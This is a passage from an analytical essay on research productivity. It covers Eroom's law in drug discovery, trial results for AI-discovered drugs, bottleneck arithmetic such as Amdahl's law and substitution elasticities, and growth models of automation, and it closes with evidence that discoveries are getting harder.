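This explains a falling trend only if ρ fell over time. Scannell and Bosley suggest that it did, because good models fell out of use once they had led to effective drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted well what would happen in people, so they produced effective drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, and companies stopped researching the diseases. Alzheimer's disease and many advanced cancers remained, and their models predict poorly. Researchers keep using these models because they have nothing better, and because the models don't lead to the effective drugs that would end the research.

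Incentives make this worse. A company can patent a new molecule, but if it builds a better model of a disease and proves a mechanism in early trials, competitors can use the result for free. Managers can also count molecules screened per week, but they can only make an educated guess at ρ.

That last difficulty also limits the evidence for the theory. To measure ρ directly, someone would have to give people a large number of candidates not yet tested in humans, including candidates that failed in the laboratory. Scannell and Bosley therefore present the decline in ρ as a hypothesis. They criticize the usual explanation that the industry picked its low-hanging fruit early, partly because it tends to be circular, since we judge how hard a drug was to find by how much work it took to find it. In their own account, discovery still gets harder over time, but because predictive models run out.

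### Would the fall have been steeper without the tools?

The tools may still have helped. New drugs had to improve on a growing stock of old ones, treat harder diseases and meet stricter rules, so an industry with the tools of 1950 might have done even worse. In the worked example, suppose ρ fell from 0.5 to 0.37 while the number of candidates screened grew from 1,000 to 100,000. The best candidate would perform no better than before, at 1.62, but if the number screened had stayed at 1,000, its performance would have dropped to 1.20.

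I find it plausible that faster screening raised productivity and other forces outweighed the gain, but nobody can observe an industry that kept its old tools, so the size of the effect is unknown. Those other forces would have to be very strong. If the tools alone would have made research ten times more productive, everything else must have cut productivity a thousandfold to leave a hundredfold fall. Candidates also fail in trials more often now than in the 1970s. Harder diseases could explain that, but it counts against the view that the tools made companies much better at choosing candidates. There is a limit to how much the tools could have helped, because failed projects account for most of the cost of research and most of the money goes on human trials, which faster screening does not speed up.

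### The recovery since 2010

The decline in productivity stopped around 2010, and approvals have roughly doubled since. Scannell calls the improvement modest compared with the earlier fall, and notes that the new drugs each have fewer eligible patients, partly because more of them treat rare diseases.

His explanation is that genetics raised ρ in some fields. If a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can build a laboratory model around that fault and choose patients who have it. This approach also works in some types of cancer, but it has helped much less with common diseases, in which no single gene matters much. *The endless frontier?*, a 2020 analysis, also mentions biomarkers, the measurable signs that doctors use to match cancer patients with treatments.

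Sequencing probably did help drug discovery by making tests more predictive where the genetics was simple. It may have had too little time to do more. Most of the fall in its cost came after 2007, and Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a new drug can take up to 15 years, so cheap genomes could hardly have affected approvals before 2010. Eroom's law is therefore weaker evidence against sequencing than against screening and combinatorial chemistry, which companies had used for much longer.

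Recent figures are mixed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, counts 79 new active substances that reached patients worldwide in 2025. Success rates across the industry held steady, but development times matched the longest of the past decade, as trials lengthened and the gaps between them grew. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) puts the forecast return on research at 7.0% in 2025, up for the third year running. Without a few obesity drugs, the return would be 2.9%. In its press release, *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns*, Deloitte adds that AI has not yet cut research costs and is probably helping to raise the cost per drug.

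### Drugs found with AI

Companies use AI mostly to design molecules and less often to choose targets. If Scannell and Bosley are right, AI that only improves the chemistry should produce candidates that are safer and ready sooner, but not much more likely to work.

Several groups have measured how AI-discovered drugs do in trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) gave the first count. Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster* reports two later counts, from the journal *Cancer Treatment Reviews* and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, along with industry averages from a trade body. Roland compared AI programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same size.

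| Source | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* | 80–90% | about 40% | Firms built around AI; 24 drugs through Phase 1 |
| *Cancer Treatment Reviews* | 77.8% | 19.5% | 129 drugs in trials by March 2026 |
| Roland | 75% | same as similar firms | Small companies, latest three years |
| Oliver Wyman | – | 45% | 46 programmes, about half unfinished |
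| Industry average | 52% | 29% | All drugs |

The advantage in Phase 1 appears in every count that covers it. Phase 2 success rates range from 19.5% to 45%, with the industry average in between. Multiplying the rates for the two phases suggests that about 15% of the 129 drugs would pass both, roughly the same as the industry average. On those numbers, AI only delays failure until a larger and more expensive trial. Roland rejected this possibility for small companies because many weak candidates would have pulled their Phase 2 success rate below that of their peers. The disease mix may explain part of the disagreement, since more than half of the 129 drugs are for cancer, which has one of the highest failure rates of any field.

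*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, explains the pattern much as Scannell and Bosley would. Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether it is safe and how the body absorbs it, and AI is good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology. The Phase 1 advantage may also come partly from the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from the chemist Andreas Bender and others that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

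Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is the clearest success so far. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule, and went from target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in about 18 months. The company puts the usual time at two and a half to four years. In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 ml over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo. That is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and mainly tested safety. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists a Phase 3 trial of about 320 patients that began in September 2026, with results due around October 2029. That trial will take about twice as long as the discovery work that AI sped up.

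Whether any AI drug has reached the market depends on the definition. In September 2026 the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a bile duct cancer drug from a company whose discovery methods combine computation, including machine learning, with experiments. In Phase 3 trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA should decide on the pill in early 2027. Its discoverers used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and chose a target that researchers already knew. Their head of research dislikes the description "first AI-approved drug". If zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, it fits the theory, since companies do best when they combine good chemistry with biology they understand.

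Other candidates failed for familiar reasons. Recursion dropped REC-994 in 2025 after longer-term results looked no different from the natural course of the disease. Schrödinger stopped developing a leukaemia drug the same year after linking it to two deaths, and Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got past an early trial.

AI could do more if it raised ρ itself, but Scannell is sceptical that it will, at least in the near term. The poorly treated diseases are the ones with poor laboratory models, and an AI system would have to learn from the data those models produce. AlphaFold learned from a large archive of reliable protein structures, but no comparable archive records which targets help patients with Alzheimer's disease. Money also still goes mostly to chemistry. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story from October 2026, cites a McKinsey estimate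 that investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, concentrated in areas such as molecule design. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, and only about 12% of candidates win approval, a share that has changed little in decades.

A few companies are trying to predict trial results. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, simulates patients and a drug's effect on them, and in July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several closely watched trials before the results were known. It has been right in five cases out of six, including a Novartis muscle drug that missed its trial goal. Novartis had expected the drug to sell $5 billion a year. BioinvestGPT wrongly predicted success for another Novartis drug, pelacarsen. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 11% of the time, so the record is too short to show that the simulations beat chance, let alone to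 estimate their ρ.

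## How much does speeding up one part of research speed up the whole?

Human trials limited what drug companies could gain from faster screening. Economists use the term "bottleneck" or "weak link" for a necessary step that stays slow while other steps get faster. If we know what share of the work a task took up before a tool arrived to help with it, we can calculate the most the tool could ever add to productivity.

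### The 1/(1−s) limit

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them writing code. She spends the other 24 reading, planning experiments, interpreting results and writing up. She then gets a tool that lets her code ten times faster. The 16 hours shrink to 1.6, so what used to be a week's research now takes 25.6 hours. If she uses the saved time for more research of the same kind, she does 40/25.6, or 1.56, times as much as before. If coding took no time, the same research would still take 24 hours, and she would do 1.67 times as much as before.

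In general, if a task takes up a share s of the time and becomes k times faster,

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1−s). Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much one faster component speeds up a computer.

Most of the gain comes early. A tool that makes a researcher's coding ten times faster raises her output by 56%, while eliminating coding time entirely would raise it by 67%. With the tool, coding takes up about 6% of her week, so making it ten times faster again would add only another 6% to her output. Making the rest of her work 20% faster would add 19%.

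In the idea production function, instant coding multiplies δ, the quality of the researchers' tools, by 1.67. In a field where β is 3, this eventually raises technology to about 19% above its old path, a one-off gain like the others.

### When steps can partly replace one another

The calculation assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. A researcher with very cheap code would probably change the mix, for instance by running a simulation in place of some experiments. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). An elasticity of 0.5 means that when coding becomes 10% cheaper relative to other work, researchers do about 5% more of it relative to the other work. With an elasticity of 0 the proportions never change. The speed-up becomes

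speed-up of the whole = ((1 − s) + s × k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

which reduces to the earlier formula when σ is 0. For coding at 40% of the week, it gives these results.

| Elasticity σ | Coding 10 times faster | Coding 100 times faster | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.44 | 2.78 |
| 0.8 | 2.22 | 3.96 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 6.31 | no limit |

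The overall speedup depends moderately on the elasticity σ if a tool makes coding ten times faster, but almost entirely on σ if a tool makes coding instant. In the instant case, the speedup has no limit if σ is 1 or more. People who disagree about σ can therefore largely agree about present tools and still expect very different results from far more capable ones.

The formula comes from a model by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In this model, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, machines can do some, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how strongly inputs depend on one another in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The median estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. That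 study looked at differences between the people on a team, though, so applying its estimate to machines that vastly outperform people is a large extrapolation.

With σ at 0.5 and machines taking a third of the research budget, making machines infinitely good at the tasks they already do would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, because the rest need microscopes, particle accelerators or buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

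Widening the range of tasks that machines do matters more. Suppose machines now do half of all research tasks. If infinitely capable AI took over 25% of the tasks that people do today, progress would be four times as fast, and at 90% it would be 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones calculates that a tenfold acceleration needs AI to take over about half of the human tasks, however well it does them. He therefore expects large gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, which depend heavily on experiments.

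### Brooks and the silver bullet

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) applied this limit to programming long before AI could write code. He predicted that no single development in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided their work into two parts. The essential part is working out what a program should do and how its pieces fit together, then testing that design. The accidental part is expressing the design in a form that a computer can run. He argued that eliminating accidental work would make programmers ten times as productive only if it took up more than nine tenths of all effort. This is the 1/(1−s) limit with s at 0.9.

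Brooks used this formula to judge the tools of his day. Most observers thought that high-level programming languages, which spare programmers from dealing with the machine's registers and bits, had raised productivity at least fivefold. By the formula, the work these languages removed must have taken up at least 80% of programmers' time. Newer languages such as Ada couldn't remove that work again, so Brooks expected less from them. The gains from time-sharing, which let programmers get results at once instead of waiting for their turn on the machine, were also limited, because people can't notice any further improvement once the response takes less than about a tenth of a second.

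Fred Brooks thought that no single innovation would raise programming productivity tenfold, but that a disciplined effort to develop and combine many of them should.

The weak point in Brooks's argument is the premise that tools help only with the accidental part of the work. That was a fair description of the tools of 1986, and it is why he doubted that AI would bring a breakthrough. He agreed with a colleague that most AI work was specific to one problem and transferred poorly to others. But the arithmetic holds without that premise. An AI system that helps to specify, design and test software does what Brooks called essential work, so s can exceed nine tenths.

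### Weak links in the whole economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the same reasoning to automation in general. They started from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity grows fast, such as farming, become a smaller share of the economy as their products get cheaper, while industries that are hard to improve take up a larger share. Growth then depends on those slower industries. They showed that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research, because the research tasks that people still do come to limit overall progress.

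Their model also explains how automation could continue for so long without speeding up growth. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, growth can stay steady. Labour still earns around two thirds of income even when people do almost none of the tasks, because the few they still do are essential and expensive.

Computers are the usual example. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on our desk than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

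On its own, this comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because computers earn only about 3% to 4% of US business income. Even if σ were 1, which implies no ceiling, a 100-million-fold improvement in an input with a constant 4% share would only double output. The change in computers' share over time is stronger evidence. It rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power kept multiplying. The share would have stayed constant if σ were 1 and risen if σ were above 1.

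In the published version of the essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones writes that many of the great inventions since the 1870s automated some of the work of having new ideas, for example through better scientific instruments. Yet apparently none changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy, though growth might have slowed without them. In a May 2026 talk with the same title as the essay, Jones raised the pessimistic possibility that AI is also just the latest idea to keep growth at 2% for a while longer.

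### Jones and Tonetti's measurements

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. In their model, each task in the economy needs either people or machines, and firms use whichever is cheaper. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3, which makes tasks poor substitutes for one another. They took growth and income shares from US government statistics. No official dataset records when machines took over each task, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated they were in each decade. It estimated that machines did about a third of tasks across private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

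One study found that automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes just as cheap as a worker. The benefit comes later, as machines improve faster than people do. The gap between their rates of improvement was at least three percentage points a year across all the industries studied, and 3.6 points in private business.

Jones and Tonetti then estimated that productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks after 1950. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but the other two thirds would have held output back. Past growth therefore came mostly from using machines for new tasks, and much less from making them better at tasks they already did.

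The 87% depends on two uncertain inputs, σ and ChatGPT's estimate of how fast automation has progressed. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss falls to 57%. If automation has gone half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report no figure for the loss in that case. They describe their use of ChatGPT as heroic and the paper's numbers as preliminary. The general conclusion that better machines on a fixed set of tasks have diminishing effects is safer than the percentage.

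They illustrate the limit with software, which is about 2% of the US economy. If AI made all the tasks that software now does infinitely productive, and people and machines elsewhere carried on as before, national income would rise by 2% when σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% when σ is 0.3. If AI did the same for cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, income would rise by about 19% when σ is 0.3.

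These are one-time changes with the set of automated tasks held fixed. For the long run, Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting output pays for more research. They ran it with two speeds of improvement:

- If machines improve at the pace of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth.
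- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is 4.2% at the start and nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's May talk, a later run of this scenario had growth reaching 13% in 2040.

So weak links slow the acceleration but don't rule it out. In the simulation, the economy buys research with ordinary output, so automation reaches research exactly as fast as it reaches everything else. The simulation therefore leaves out the possibility that AI automates research much sooner than nursing or building, as well as any bottlenecks specific to research.

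### Can people move to the slow step?

People whose work a tool takes over can help with the slow step, but this doesn't raise the 1/(1−s) limit, which already assumes that they move. The researcher in the example spends all of her 14.4 saved hours on more research. If she couldn't, and the steps had to stay in fixed proportions, faster coding would not increase her output.

The objection that people could move to other work does apply to the figures for infinite software and cognitive work, which assume people stay in their current jobs. Letting them move multiplies the result by a further 1/(1−s). For cognitive work, that raises the gain from 19% to about 78%, which is still finite, if we assume that office workers would be as productive at wiring buildings or caring for patients as the people who do those jobs now. The objection applies less to the long-run simulations, because in them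 the whole workforce shares the remaining human tasks.

Radiology is an example of people shifting toward the tasks machines don't do. Jones recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and when machines help with that part, the rest becomes more valuable.

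Some slow steps don't get faster when more people work on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that in AI research, it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has made a model better. More researchers can try more changes at once, but the result of each change still takes just as long to arrive.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related objection to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern and nobody can aim research at the bottleneck. In reality, people can make a lot of money by doing that.

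This is a fair criticism of the model, but the same incentive existed throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti measured. Firms have always gained most by automating their most expensive human tasks, yet private businesses automated about 2% of their remaining tasks a year, and the pace slowed slightly after 2000. Incentives also don't always direct effort to the slow step. AI drug investment, for example, is concentrated on molecule design, which isn't the slow step. Coey is probably right that effort will shift towards bottlenecks, but past experience gives little reason to expect that shift to remove them quickly.

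### Can organisations redesign the work?

An organisation can also change the steps themselves by dropping some, merging others, or doing more of whichever have become faster. The proportions between steps are then no longer fixed, so σ is higher in the long run than in the short run. Delays like the one behind the computer productivity paradox fit this. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, earlier technologies showed up in economic data only once businesses had adapted their processes.

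How much redesign achieves depends on how far it raises σ. In the coding example, increasing σ from 0 to 0.5 raises the ceiling from 1.67 to 2.78, but σ would have to reach 1 to remove the ceiling. Businesses have had half a century to reorganise around computers, yet the income share of computers has fallen since 2000. This suggests that computing remained a poor substitute for the other things businesses need, even after extensive redesign. This evidence is an average for the whole economy, though, and the elasticity could be higher in a particular field of research.

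Coey's better argument is that people and AI often do a task together. Jones and Tonetti assume that a machine either does a task or has no effect on how well people do it. If AI also helps with the work people still do, the slow step speeds up even though nobody has automated it. A small improvement to a large, slow step increases total output more than a huge improvement to a small, fast one. Suppose coding takes no time and AI makes the other 60% of the researcher's week twice as fast. She would then get through 3.33 times as much research, double the supposed ceiling.

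The limit on the overall speedup applies only to a tool that speeds up one step of research. Anyone who applies it to a general-purpose AI system has to count the time spent on all the work the system helps with, of which coding is only a part.

Coey also suggests that the model include digital workers, whose number could grow far faster than the human population. This helps less than it seems to, because in Jones and Tonetti's terms a digital worker is another kind of machine and relieves the shortage of people only at tasks it can do.

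### What if AI does every task?

If s reaches 1, no unautomated part remains to hold back the rest, and 1/(1−s) has no upper bound. Growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's simulations when machines can do everything, and Aghion and colleagues allow for the same result when AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Researchers in this debate accept the mathematics but disagree over whether s will reach 1, how soon, and whether full automation would make every step fast.

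The ceiling rises steeply near the end:

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Most the whole can speed up (σ = 0) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.67 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit |

Halving the share of research that a tool can't speed up doubles the maximum overall speedup. A tool that keeps taking over new tasks can therefore keep raising that maximum, even if it never takes over all of them, unlike a tool that only gets better at the same task. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) bases its argument on this effect. As AI systems replace people in more research tasks, each improvement in their software speeds up a larger share of the work than the last. The paper also lists hard-to-automate tasks among the things that could hold progress back.

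Some growth models include a similar process. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better AI gets more research out of the same computer chips and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The first effect alone runs into a ceiling, which the second raises. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

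In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, if 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually drops to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, set at about 0.5% a year. The economy ends up far richer, but the gain is one-off. At the historical pace of improvement, this outcome looks identical to full automation for the next 75 years, so growth figures could not be used to tell early on which one to expect.

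Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some tasks for several decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night and rewiring a renovated building. The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, because what AI systems learn now carries over from one task to another. On this view, the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are a poor guide to what comes next. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and argues that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits growth.

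That last claim goes too far. The elasticity applies to whatever is scarce, not only labour, and Bayesian Investor expects weak links to remain after 2030, mostly ones like energy supply. But the criticism of the data is sound, because a record of machines that each did one thing can't show how fast machines that learn many things will spread. Much depends on that speed. Growth in 2040 is a little over 2% in one of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios and nearly 10% in the other. The forecast for 2030 also assumes that general-purpose robots will arrive on time, which depends on hardware as much as on AI.

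Automating every research task would not make every task fast. In Benjamin Jones's model, if machines took over all research tasks but were on average only as good as the machines laboratories use now, progress would be just 2.25 times as fast. Many steps are mostly waiting. An AI system that plans and analyses a clinical trial without help still has to wait for the patients to respond, and one that designs its own successor still needs enough computing power to test the design.

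## Why does rising difficulty use up the gain?

Even if a tool sped up every step of research, growth in a field where discoveries get harder would drift back to its old rate, because researchers would reach the harder problems sooner. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimates of β, which measures how quickly discoveries get harder. They are about 3 for the US economy and 0.2 for computer chips.

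### Eighteen times as many researchers for the same Moore's law

Bloom and his colleagues define research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage growth divided by the number of "effective researchers" working on it. They count effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. A company that spends $100 million a year when skilled workers earn $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if it employs only 600 people and spends the other $40 million on laboratories and computers.

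The number of transistors that fit on a chip has grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, a doubling every two years known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by half about every ten years.

Crops are a good check because an ear of corn today is much the same as one from fifty years ago, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of the evidence on What's New Under the Sun. Corn and soybean yields kept rising at a steady rate while research on them grew sixfold, or more than twentyfold counting only breeding and genetic engineering, not pesticides and fertilisers. Cotton and wheat yields, however, kept growing through long periods when research effort on those crops stayed roughly flat.

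In medicine, Bloom and his colleagues counted the years of life saved per clinical trial or publication on a disease. That number fell in the long run, though it held steady or rose in some periods, mostly before 1990. Most companies listed on US stock markets had less sales growth per researcher in one decade than in the decade before. Across the whole economy, the number of effective researchers has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen about 41-fold. Productivity fell by more than the number of researchers rose because economic growth also slowed.

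The pattern also appears outside the United States. Clancy describes a study by Boeing and Hünermund that found a similar decline among German firms and a steeper one in China. Results for Japanese manufacturing were mixed, with a small overall decline that was not statistically significant. Besiroglu compared the number of people publishing on computer vision with progress on 56 benchmarks. The number of researchers rose about tenfold, but progress didn't speed up.

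### What the figures imply about β

If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, β is the logarithm of the rise in effort divided by the logarithm of the rise in technology. Over about 43 years, growth of 35% a year multiplies transistor counts by about 3.4 million, or nearly 22 doublings. Research effort rose 18-fold to sustain that growth, so β is about 0.19, and each doubling raised the research needed to keep up the pace by only 14%.

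Corn yields roughly doubled while research on them rose 6-fold on a broad count and 20-fold on a narrow one, which puts β for corn at 2.6 and above 4 respectively. In chips, each doubling needed only 14% more research, but research productivity still fell quickly because the doublings came so fast. Research productivity can therefore fall steeply over time even when β is low, and β determines how much of a tool's gain survives.

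### Why better tools didn't reverse the fall

These figures already include the effect of better tools. The 1,000 effective researchers in the example include the $40 million of equipment, and if that money buys better equipment each year, the improvement counts as higher research productivity. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold despite half a century of better microscopes, computers and design software, some of which ran on chips it had helped design. If those tools made each researcher five times as productive, researchers with the tools of 1971 would have needed about 90 times the original effort to keep Moore's law going.

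A kitchen example in Clancy's review illustrates how good the tools would have had to be. Suppose a food scientist invents one recipe a year. When 10 recipes exist, that is 10% growth, and when 100 exist, it is 1%. The same work produces a smaller percentage gain, even though recipes haven't become any harder to invent. To keep growth at 10%, the scientist's kitchen would have to improve as fast as the stock of recipes grows, so that by the hundredth recipe one person could invent ten a year.

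Some growth models assume that a fixed quantity of research resources always yields the same number of ideas, but that the economy keeps getting better at making those resources. The same number of researchers then has more of them to use every year, and growth stays constant. Bloom and his colleagues tested this prediction, and it failed. Tools improved, but more slowly than the work grew.

### Three reasons research gets harder

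The simplest explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Clancy compared Iowa's corn harvests in 1963 and 2020 and found that the yield per plant was about the same. Yields per acre more than doubled because farmers now grow more than twice as many plants on each acre. Breeding plants to tolerate crowding worked for decades, but it can't go on forever because plants need light and water, and the next approach may take more research. A better tool gets breeders to that limit sooner. This explanation is hard to test on its own because, as Scannell and Bosley noted about drugs, it tends to be circular.

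Researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors either spends longer in education or masters a narrower field. Narrower experts then have to work in larger teams. Each response reduces what one person can do alone. For someone who would otherwise do research from age 25 to 65, five more years of training would take up an eighth of their career. In a 2005 version of the paper, Jones tested six predictions of the theory on records of individual inventors. The data were consistent with all six, which supports the theory but doesn't prove it, since more expensive equipment could also have made teams larger.

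The burden of knowledge is the part of rising difficulty that information tools might relieve. A search engine or an AI tutor could shorten the time a newcomer needs to reach the frontier. But knowledge keeps accumulating, so a single improvement in learning would offset the burden for a few decades at most. To keep offsetting it, learning tools would have to improve as fast as knowledge grows.

Duplication, the λ of the idea production function, depends on how many people are working and would reduce output per researcher even if problems never got harder. Figures on effort and progress alone can't separate it from β. For the whole economy, they are consistent with λ at 1 and β at 3, or with λ at 0.5 and β at 1.5. Doubling δ eventually raises technology by 26% if β is 3 and by 59% if β is 1.5. The larger figure holds only if the tool makes discoveries quicker without causing more duplication.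 If it acts like a doubling of the workforce, so that twice as many projects pursue the same ideas, the gain is 26% either way.

### Is it ideas that are getting harder to find?

An OECD essay reviewing the replies to Bloom and his colleagues finds wide agreement that steady percentage growth has usually needed more and more research, but disagreement about what this means.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, object that the data show exponential growth getting harder to achieve, not ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and his colleagues had already conceded that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some senses have been a more accurate title. Alston and Pardey are right about the word "ideas", as the recipe example shows. But the distinction makes little difference to what a tool can do, because the growth rate falls back whether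 each idea takes more research to find or adds a smaller percentage.

Others suspect that the case studies measure the wrong goals. Crop scientists also work on resistance to drought and pests, which hardly affects yields in a good year. Clancy accepts this but calculates that research productivity in corn could have stayed constant only if the share of research aimed at yields had fallen by 83% to 95%. In chips, the share aimed at density would have had to fall from 100% to about 5%. It is hard to believe that research goals changed that much.

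*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger challenge to the view that ideas are getting harder to find, using 45 years of data on the patents of every US firm. Patents per unit of research input have gone up. The link between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady, which suggests that patents have not come to represent smaller advances. Instead, the growth that patents don't account for has declined. On this reading, firms find ideas as well as ever, and something else is holding growth down.

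*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, suggests what that something else might be. It estimates that the return on research rose sharply, but that innovations also became obsolete faster because each firm's new technology increasingly displaced its rivals'. If so, a better research tool would help every firm that buys it, but part of each firm's gain would come at another's expense, much as happened with papers in the BITNET journals.

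Neither result refutes the evidence from chips and corn, because transistors per chip and bushels per acre are physical quantities. One company can't raise the industry's best density by taking customers from another. But the company studies weaken the claim for the economy as a whole, where the measure of progress is cruder, so the β of 3 deserves less confidence than the β of 0.2.

### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

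In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology have become less disruptive. A disruptive work, in their sense, makes earlier work obsolete, while a consolidating one builds on it. They measured this by looking at what later papers cite:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

- a is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of the sources in its reference list.
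- b is the number that cite both the work and at least one of those sources.
- c is the number that cite the sources and skip the work.

The score runs from 1, when every later paper cites the work but not its predecessors, to −1, when every later paper cites both. If 60 later papers cite only the work, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the predecessors, the score is 0.4. The average score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

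*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) traces the decline to references missing from the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero and the paper scores 1. Most papers recorded this way do have references, but the database failed to capture them. These gaps were more common for old papers, so the average score fell as record-keeping improved. A plotting error left these papers out of the published charts, but the calculation still included them.

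Park and his colleagues replied in 2025, using the critics' dataset, measure and statistical model, and still found a decline about as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. Petersen and colleagues looked at 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found that, after controls, the trend was no larger than noise. Their sample leaves out the decades before 1990, when the reported fall was steepest.

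*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, the large majority of which report a decline. Its five authors, who include Park, Leahey and Funk, found the studies mainly by following citations to four papers, two of which Funk co-wrote. Many of the 105 also use versions of the same citation-based score on overlapping databases, so a flaw in the score would affect many of the results. The studies that avoid citations are more persuasive. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had dropped by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak.

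The decline is probably real but smaller than first reported, and it is only indirect evidence of rising difficulty. In one of the listed studies, the share of papers with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about the same. A positive β would explain why many more scientists produced the same number of breakthroughs, but so would Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation that scientists are rewarded for quantity.

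Disruptiveness rose in AI research after 2014, and highly disruptive patents recovered after 2008, especially in information technology. These exceptions may matter more than the trend, since difficulty might partly reset when a new field opens. Growth models that compete with Charles Jones's make a similar assumption.

### Second-wave models: more products instead of harder problems

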